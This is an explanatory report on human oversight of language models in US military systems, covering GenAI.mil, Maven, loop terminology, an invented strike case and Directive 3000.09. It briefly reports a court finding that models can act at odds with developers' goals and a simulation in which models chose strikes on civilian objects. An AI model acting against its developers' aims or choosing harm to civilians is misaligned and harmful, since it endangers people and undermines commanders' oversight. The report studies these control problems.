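# Human oversight of large language models in military information systems

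## Where are language models used in military information systems?

Armed forces depend on networks, databases and applications to write orders, track supplies, read intelligence reports and plan operations. Since 2024, US defence and intelligence agencies have been adding commercial language models to these information systems, from the families the public knows as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Human oversight means the ways people keep control of what such a model contributes. A clerk who reads a draft before sending it exercises oversight, and so does a commander who approves or rejects a recommended target. How demanding oversight is depends largely on the task, since much the same software can produce an error in a travel form or a wrong target location.

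### The systems and where they run

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code or instructions in reply to a prompt. It builds the reply piece by piece, each time calculating which fragment is likely to come next, given the prompt and everything in the reply so far. Training fixes the numbers behind that calculation, called the weights. Last night's intelligence reports therefore play no part in the answer unless somebody, or another program, puts them into the prompt. Nothing in the procedure guarantees a true answer, and a false one often reads just as fluently. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, treats it as undisputed that models can produce responses at odds with their developers' goals, or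 reflect mistaken judgments in their training data. (The Pentagon here means the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.)

An agent is a language model with tools that let it carry out a series of actions as well as answer questions. A program reads each of the model's outputs. If the output is a command, such as "search this folder" or "send this message", the program executes it and adds the result to the prompt. This repeats until the task is finished. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's model Claude can work this way without continuing direction from the user, and the risk of bad output rises with little or no human supervision.

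Decision-support systems gather information and recommend options to a person who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. It places them in US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle, where they mostly help with the first two steps by turning raw data into a picture of the situation, and can then rank courses of action for the third. Machine learning has replaced much of the hand-written logic of the early systems with patterns extracted from data. A modern system can combine several kinds of model, such as one to pick out tanks in drone video, another to sort intercepted signals, and a language model to draft the briefing.

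Wood and colleagues want people to stop saying "AI" in such debates because a criticism of one component may not apply to another. In oversight, for example, an officer can often check an image-recognition model's label by looking at the picture, but has to go back to the documents to check a language model's summary.

In a cloud deployment, the model runs in a data centre that users reach over a network. The strongest models are usually deployed this way because the largest models need racks of specialised chips. Edge deployment puts a copy of the model on a device in the field, such as a drone or a vehicle. The copy works without a network link, but the device's memory and power supply limit how big it can be. An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, so staff have to bring in the model and each later version by a controlled transfer.

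These descriptions overlap. A secret data centre may be both a cloud, because it serves one model to thousands of users in other buildings, and air-gapped, because the entire network stays off the public internet. The Pentagon keeps separate networks for different levels of secrecy: an unclassified one for ordinary and "controlled" business, SIPR for secret material and JWICS for top secret. It also grades cloud services by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data.

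### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models for unclassified work, intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. All three have cleared Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had announced ChatGPT's addition more than six months earlier in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

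A user types a question or instruction, often with files attached, and gets back a draft, a summary or a plan. The same user then edits it, passes it on or throws it away. The Pentagon mentions planning, policy, logistics and administration in its description of ChatGPT Mil, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of travel forms. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes how a GenAI.mil Task Force works with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to streamline their routines. Officials have also used AI to write reports to Congress and boasted of it, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

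That last use is only loosely office work. Legislators supervise the military partly through reports to Congress, and a reader usually cannot tell from the text which sentences a person wrote or checked. Some managers still push hard for adoption. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who had told staff not to bring in any product that they had not run through AI at least once.

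Officials have given different counts of GenAI.mil's users. James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it. He put the number of "power users", who use generative AI almost daily, at about half a million, and said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI of any kind when the second Trump administration began (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official.

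The portal cannot have had more users in a single week than in its whole existence, so either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials were counting different things, such as accounts and people. Hale's June figure of 1.5 million fits steady growth towards either number. OpenAI wrote in February that 3 million personnel used the platform, but that is the number of people the Pentagon meant to have access. Mazol's rough estimate of half a million daily users is probably the best guide to how much model output needs checking.

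### Intelligence analysis on classified networks

Language models do similar basic work on classified systems, but with secret documents. Pentagon officials have said that Claude summarised dense reports so that analysts could review them more quickly, and helped teams organise logistics data and find gaps in supply, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, which relays reporting by CBS News. Anthropic's chief executive gave a wider list of uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026): intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning, and cyber operations. The statement does not say how often anyone used the model for each, and Anthropic had an interest in showing how much the military relied on it. The Pentagon officials' account agrees with the statement at least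 on analysis and planning.

The analyst is the first person to act on a summary and may build it into an assessment. A planner or commander then acts on the assessment, perhaps without seeing any of the original reports. An error at the first step can therefore pass through later steps before it reaches anyone able to notice it. Omissions are harder to catch than errors in what the summary includes, because an analyst can compare each sentence with its source but has to read the full source to find out what was left out.

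ChatGPT and Grok have now both replaced Claude in at least one major classified system, Palantir's Maven. Harper reported that Mazol told the September conference the Pentagon would extend the most advanced commercial models to SIPR, JWICS and Special Access Programs, which restrict access even further. Up to that point, classified use seems to have run largely through particular systems and contractors, with no equivalent of GenAI.mil open to everyone with a clearance.

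### Targeting support in the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, from the data-analysis company Palantir, brings information from many military sources into one display and helps staff use it to plan and run operations. It is named after Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Project Maven used image recognition years before military networks had language models, and the two remain separate components of the system.

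Targeting systems take in imagery, sensor readings and written reports. Image-recognition models mark possible vehicles, launchers or buildings. Staff examine these detections, nominate some of them as targets and compare ways of striking them, and a commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses. The language model handles the text around this process. Palantir's account of another of its products, MetaConstellation, partly illustrates this division of work. Palantir says that computer-vision models detect and track objects, language-processing software searches written material for clues to an enemy's location and intentions, and users query the whole collection in plain English. Wood and colleagues, who summarise that account, warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without examining it.

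It is harder to establish how much language models do in Maven itself. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. His remarks, reported in Vincent, show that language models run inside Maven, but they don't show which steps the models perform. They would fit a model that looks up which units are near a bridge or one that drafts a ranked list of targets, which needs far closer supervision.

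Maven is also no longer used only for targeting. A five-year contract in May 2024 was to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps then opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), under licences that took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

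Many of these people are not involved in choosing targets. The system now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, as quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The user count therefore shows how many people use a general-purpose data platform, but gives little indication of how many review targets. It also does not separate those who use the built-in language models from those who only look at the map.

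### Software and administrative agents

An agent receives a task and access to some tools and records, then changes those records, for example by completing a form, editing a program or sending a message. In software work, an agent may read a body of code, alter several files, run the tests and try again if they fail. The agent takes these steps itself, and a person may see only the result unless whoever set it up has required approval along the way.

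A senior official said in the first half of 2026 that the Pentagon's workforce had created 100,000 agents with GenAI.mil, Harper reported in September. In July, the portal's task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build more. But one official with access to the portal told Vincent, also in September, that it was impossible to build agents there. The official could not connect other software to the portal or have it work inside an email inbox, and claimed to do four hours' worth of work on government systems in 20 minutes at home with a privately paid Claude subscription.

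The most likely explanation is that the two sides mean different things by "agent". ChatGPT Mil offers "custom GPTs", which are saved versions of the chatbot with standing instructions and reference files for a recurring job. An organisation can easily accumulate 100,000 of these, most of which would only produce text for somebody to copy elsewhere. An agent in the stricter sense needs permission to act in other systems, which the frustrated official lacked. If this is right, the headline number greatly overstates how much software acts on its own in the department's offices.

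This may change. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference as Mazol that the department was rethinking how it integrates agents and mapping out the work they could do. He expected limits on computing capacity to be difficult to overcome and wanted to use models of the right size for each job to reduce running costs, according to Harper.

### Adoption since 2024

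US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's dedicated models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. In June the Pentagon and the government's purchasing agency authorised Claude for cloud work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, and in July the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California included all these dates in its statement of undisputed facts. OpenAI, Google and xAI also had Pentagon contracts by February 2026, but Anthropic was the first to be cleared for classified systems, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

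For a time this left classified work dependent on a single supplier, which Michael later called a mistake regardless of the company. This became a practical problem at the end of February 2026, when the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks, Scientific American reported. Installing a replacement took much longer. In mid-March, Stanley expected to need more than a month just to start the transition away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

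The dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. Google's models were the only ones available there until ChatGPT and Grok arrived at the end of August. That same week, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented the expansion as a push to take AI deeper into everyday military work.

Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He did not say whether this meant 90% of systems, users or volume of work. Everything on Maven had moved "months ago", Vincent reported, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Even by his figure, about a tenth of the classified work still ran on Anthropic's models more than six months after the order to stop. The legal position was unsettled for most of that time. The district court ruled against the government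 in August, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

### Other armed forces

NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. According to NATO's announcement, the system includes large language models. In Israel, the signals-intelligence Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications in 2024, according to a joint investigation that The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published in March 2025. The investigation did not establish whether the unit had used the model. Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, described in a 2024 paper how they had adapted Meta's freely downloadable Llama model into a military question-answering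 tool called ChatBIT. The paper is evidence of research and does not show that Chinese units rely on such a tool. A frequently cited example from Ukraine involves facial recognition rather than language models. Clearview AI has offered the country its facial-recognition system, which Wood and colleagues describe as drawing on some 2 billion images from Russian social media.

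## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean for a language model?

Officials and suppliers who want to show that people control these systems usually mention a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Both phrases predate language models. Engineers and lawyers developed them for machines with one definable job, such as shooting down a missile, and the phrases do not apply well to software that writes summaries and drafts plans.

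### From control engineering to weapons

In control engineering, a loop is a feedback cycle in which a device measures something, acts on the measurement and measures again, as a thermostat does. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) traces the human in the loop to a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

In the debate on autonomous weapons, "the loop" took on a narrower meaning, the cycle of selecting a target and engaging it. *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, used the term this way and called for a ban on weapons that could select and engage targets without a person. DiNapoli notes that many people now equate this loop with Boyd's "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle. But Boyd's cycle starts earlier, and a language model does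 much of its work before anyone selects a target.

### In, on and over the loop

A human is in the loop if the system does not act until a person approves the action. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) gives the example of the armed drones of the time, which could select targets and deliver force only with a human command.

This arrangement fails when approval becomes routine. Campaigners describe a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else about the target. DiNapoli gives a real example, the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as close to the limit of human reaction. The phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum for what the person knows or does, and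 DiNapoli says it makes no difference whether they are awake.

A human is on the loop if the system proceeds on its own while a person watches and can intervene. This arrangement is attractive because it is fast. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, told senators in 2020 that the military had to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" so that machines could do what they do well and people could keep the key ethical decisions.

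Supervision depends on attention, though, and attention lapses when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, lists passive monitoring and shallower engagement among the dangers of supervised systems. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping because of short decision times and automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. ARI campaigns on AI policy, but psychologists have studied automation bias in experiments since the 1990s. Human Rights Watch allowed for the problem from the start by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

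"Over the loop" has no settled definition. It generally means that people set the goals and limits in advance and review the overall results. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose a similar idea under another name. They start from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how, and extend it to machines that act within a commander's stated intent.

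The weakness here is delay. DiNapoli imagines an officer who cannot follow every drone in a swarm but can correct the swarm once reports come back, and compares her to somebody who stops the microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. By then some of the popcorn has burnt, and the swarm could already have struck the wrong people. With a language model, even a late warning may never come, because an incomplete summary looks just like a complete one.

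### Why the terms fit a language model poorly

Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on how the loop is defined. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers driving the car, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. Experts on weapons also disagree about what the loop includes. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who merely gives the initial order to be out of the loop, while the jurist James Baker has argued that some human is always in it, because a human wrote the code and chose to use it.

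For a weapon, the loop can be defined around the moment of firing, but a language model has no equivalent moment because its output may be a summary, a ranking or a draft order. An ordinary chatbot has no effect until somebody uses its reply, so it always has a human in the loop, even when the user pastes the reply into a briefing without reading it.

In 2020, before military networks had today's language models, the US Army tested three systems that together can do most of the work of selecting targets. TITAN compiled data from many sensors, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. None of the three is a weapon system, as the Army lawyer Michael Meier pointed out in remarks that DiNapoli cites. A language model could likewise support every step before a strike while a person still fires the weapon. Transformer's *What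 you need to know about autonomous weapons* raises a related doubt about OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, since it is hard to tell without the full contract what people will be in the loop *for*.

The other difficulty is that the model's output shapes what the decision-maker sees. Drinkall (2025) says in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that systems that gather and display battlefield data sharpen awareness, while systems that suggest courses of action reshape the range of decisions. Summaries blur this distinction because they help an officer understand the situation but also keep whatever they omit out of the decision.

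Drinkall's experiment gives some idea of how much the choice of model can affect the suggestions. In 90 simulated crises, Meta's Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Google's Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These numbers are a poor guide to present military systems because newer models have replaced both, and the tested models were acting as simulated nations, not advising an officer. Still, the difference suggests that two headquarters with different suppliers could start from different lists of options.

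### A strike in five steps

An invented case shows what can go wrong. A headquarters is considering a strike on a warehouse where an enemy unit keeps rocket launchers.

1. *Raw reports.* The headquarters holds sixty reports on the site from the past week, including drone logs, intercepted calls and notes from informants. One informant's note, two lines long, mentions that displaced families have started sleeping in the east wing and leave at dawn.
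2. *Model summary.* An analyst asks a language model to reduce the sixty reports to a page. The page covers the launchers, the guards and the nearby road, which is busy by day and almost empty after dark. Every sentence matches a source. The families, who appear in one report out of sixty, are missing.
3. *List of options.* A planner pastes the page into the model and asks for options. The model offers a night strike, a day strike and further surveillance, and ranks the night strike first because fewer civilians will be on the road.
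4. *Staff recommendation.* Staff compare weapons, work out whether the blast would reach the road and consult a legal adviser. All of them rely on the page. They recommend the night strike as the least dangerous to civilians.
5. *Commander's approval.* The commander asks specifically about civilians, hears about the road and approves.

The commander was fully in the loop as Human Rights Watch used the phrase, since the strike needed an explicit human command, and the commander asked the right question. But the information about the families was lost at the second step, and no later step could restore it. The model could not have recovered it when listing the options, because the planner's prompt contained only the summary. Everybody's concern for civilians then moved the strike towards the hours when the families were inside.

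Headquarters have to condense reports, and did so long before they had language models. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that AI can improve command by condensing field data as it moves up the chain. A tired analyst might also have left out the informant's note, but would have read it and might have remembered it when the commander asked about civilians. When a model writes the summary, there may be nobody at the headquarters who has read the note. A model used at many headquarters could also repeat the same kind of omission at all of them.

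### What a person needs for control to be real

"Meaningful human control" is meant to describe both whether a person is involved and how well. The campaign group Article 36 brought the term into international talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. States have never agreed on a definition, and the UN's group of governmental experts has lately preferred "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues.

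DiNapoli compares definitions from Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They differ in detail, but most require good information, time to think, an understanding of the system and some way to intervene. A person relying on a language model needs all of these, as well as the authority to refuse.

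The information has to be independent of the model. None of the four definitions requires this, probably because they were written for weapons, and a weapon's operator often has a separate view of the target. With a language model, the description of the target may be the model's output. In the warehouse case, a second analyst could have found the families by reading the original reports, but not by reading the summary, however carefully.

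Time is scarcest at the end of the process. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who must answer for AI-derived target recommendations "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". Nobody can read sixty reports in that time, so the useful check has to come earlier, when the analyst receives the summary and no aircraft is waiting.

Competence means knowing both the subject and how the model tends to fail. An officer who expects only invented facts may not look for omissions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls for domain knowledge and training in the pitfalls of the approving role. DiNapoli doesn't think operators need to understand the code, just as a soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newton's laws, but he expects the developers to understand what they built.

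A commander has the authority to refuse a strike, but the analyst at the second step, who was best placed to notice the missing note, may not have the authority to delay a briefing while somebody rereads the reports. DiNapoli draws on a list of nine roles that people play in automated decisions, by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price. Some people correct errors, some are there to take the blame, and some are "warm bodies" whose presence preserves a job. All of them count as humans in the loop, but a person who corrects errors needs the power to change the result.

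Finally, someone must be able to stop the action. Stopping a strike means calling off the aircraft, while stopping a faulty summary means finding everyone who has received it or built on it, which is possible only if the system records where the text went. DiNapoli considers a general requirement to intervene too strict, because dozens of countries already use defensive weapons that may fire before an operator can react. This is a good argument for incoming rockets, but it is much weaker for a planned strike, where staff may have hours between the summary and the attack.

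### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of what human oversight is for. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility and treats the machine as part of the process by which people decide and act. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The philosophers borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. Their own example is whether children are present at a target. For a fact P and a method M of finding out about it, the test has two parts:

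- If P were true, M would indicate that P is true.
- If P were false, M would not indicate that P is true.

Let P be "families sleep in the warehouse", and let M be the chain from the reports to the commander. The chain passes the second part, because if no families slept there, the commander would not have heard of any. It fails the first because the page would have been the same with or without the families. Every sentence on the page was accurate, but the commander could not learn from it whether families slept there.

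Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave good results until somebody showed it a husky in the snow. They accept that no system tracks perfectly and that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. An overall accuracy score is a poor threshold for summaries because it doesn't separate harmless omissions, such as what the guards eat, from omissions that change the decision, such as the families.

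Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can come from an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who was sober when they started drinking.

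Tracing requires the same person to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does both, because the programmers know the limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. The warehouse case could easily be similar. The supplier's engineers may know that summaries tend to lose details that appear only once, while the commander signs for the strike believing that the summary is complete.

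In their account, users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make this check feasible. A supplier of summarising software might fulfil its duty by linking each sentence to its source and listing the reports the summary left out. Even full control would not make an attack lawful, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude system for an unlawful strike may satisfy both conditions and is then plainly to blame.

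### Control without approving each output

Many military writers disagree that a person must approve each output. They argue that the commander is responsible, and that control comes from design, testing, training and orders together. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had said that a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was no longer possible, but that someone would always be accountable.

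DiNapoli defends a version of this view. People can exercise control while designing and testing a system, while operating it and while overseeing it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. When C-RAM fires by itself, it relies on engineers' earlier judgements about what counts as a threat. He argues that a person need not review everything the machine reviewed, just as a conductor need not play every instrument.

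Hepworth and colleagues add practical reasons. An enemy can jam the link on which constant human control depends, and waiting for approval gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. But when they compare machines with the principles of mission command, they find that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding and commander's intent apply only in part.

The legal scholar Roorda has made a similar case about weapons. He argues that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control even when no operator takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not have to be close in time or space, but they object that a procedure can require commanders to understand an autonomous system without ensuring that they do. A general would have to judge, among other things, how the system copes with that battlefield,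 whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how well its operators are trained. Commanders who get used to relying on computers may also feel less responsible for the results.

For office work, the case against approving every output is strong, because the Pentagon cannot give every daily user of generative AI a second reader. Targeting is different, partly because testing works best on narrow tasks. C-RAM has to recognise only a few kinds of incoming object, but a summarising model may receive reports on anything. A test can at best show how often the model omits something important, not which future summaries will do so. DiNapoli's conductor also hears the orchestra directly, an advantage the commander in the warehouse case lacks.

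DiNapoli recognises part of the problem in his example of an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. She controls the wording of her request, but he considers her control an illusion if the developers do not understand how the platform produces its list. He accepts that extensive testing can provide that understanding, much as Kepler could describe the motion of the planets more than fifty years before Newton explained it. But intelligence reports are less regular than planetary orbits, and next week's will contain things that no tester has seen. If testing cannot show that a model will keep a detail like the informant's note, then by DiNapoli's own rule the control has to come from another stage, most obviously from a person who reads the reports.

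## Which decisions do law and policy reserve for a person?

Few written rules require anyone to read the reports behind a model's summary. US law and policy focus on the use of force, and they cover weapons in much more detail than the information that leads to their use. The central text is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also cites.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

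The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, governs how the department develops and uses weapons that can perform some functions without an operator. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress, and it binds only the department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the 2023 version does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

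The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator watches and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.

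The directive prohibits neither kind. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon system.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This design requirement does not oblige a person to approve each attack, and a weapon that selects its own targets can meet it.

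The directive does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that works on weapons policy, criticised this omission when the 2023 text appeared. The US government has defended the word in UN talks as deliberately flexible. It argues that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting, and that people also exercise judgment when they decide where and when to use a weapon. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because someone has to decide how strict a flexible standard is in each case, and here the Pentagon decides for itself.

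A weapon must also break off an attack or get more input from the operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended. The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to turn its functions on and off. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Relevant personnel should be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources, which would be difficult if the weapon relied on a large language model.

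### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must all approve it. Before the weapon enters service, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or intended targets requires a new review.

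Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and fire only at objects
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

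C-RAM, which fires at incoming rockets and shells, fits the second group. The first exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, which may be capable of more autonomy. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. Commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but the weapon itself may have no technical barrier to that use.

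The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The duties to design for human judgment and to follow the law of war still apply under a waiver. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the policy does not cover laboratory research or early field experiments.

### Why target recommendations may fall outside the directive

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and any system that is not a weapon system. On the simplest reading, it does not cover software that summarises reports or ranks targets, because such software does not fire anything.

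Suppose the aircraft in the warehouse case drops a guided bomb on the building the commander chose. The bomb is at most a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive covers it. The language model that omitted the displaced families runs on a headquarters network, and nobody has to submit it for senior review.

There is an argument for the opposite reading. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes the related equipment, services and personnel that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. If a unit cannot find targets without its targeting software, the software is arguably part of the weapon. The directive also lists identifying potential targets and pointing them out to operators among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. Even on this reading, the software would be subject to the rules on testing and clear controls but not to senior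 review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes changing the definition so that the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, counts as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal suggests that the current text does not clearly cover the software.

Even where the directive applies, it sets no minimum for what an operator must know about a target before selecting it. It defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, so an officer who clicks on the first line of a model's list has selected a target. For cyber operations, the directive does not require a person to select the target at all.

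The directive also reproduces five ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020, which cover all of the department's AI and not only weapons. One requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use AI. An analyst who passes on a careless summary could breach this principle, but it does not require the analyst to read the original reports or a second person to check the summary.

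### The rules that changed in 2026

President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review of the directive every year after that. The general rule had required the Pentagon to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Just Security reported that the update was still pending on 24 July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

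The administration's NSPM-11 calls for AI systems to be controllable, defining this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop satisfies this definition, which does not mention approval in advance.

The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That guidance included an October 2024 framework with some of the few US rules on military AI outside weapons. The framework barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without sufficiently warning readers. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. Both rules fit the warehouse case better than anything in Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 ordered a classified annex and, within 90 days, a new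 policy on AI in national security systems. Either could contain replacement rules.

In the Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called for models free from supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use. He gave the acquisition office 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. He also directed the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, which could affect the 2020 principles.

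NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the order somewhat more broadly, as applying to AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

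The standard "any lawful use" terms leave in place every requirement for a human decision in law and Pentagon policy, but they prevent a supplier from adding its own through a usage policy. A supplier could not, for example, insist that a person confirm every target. The only remaining limits would be the law and the department's own rules, and breaching an internal rule is not necessarily unlawful.

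### The human-control clause in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its agreement on classified networks in late February 2026 and published extracts the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems as a red line. The contract language on the same page is much narrower. It bars the Pentagon from using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also bars using the system to make other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules.

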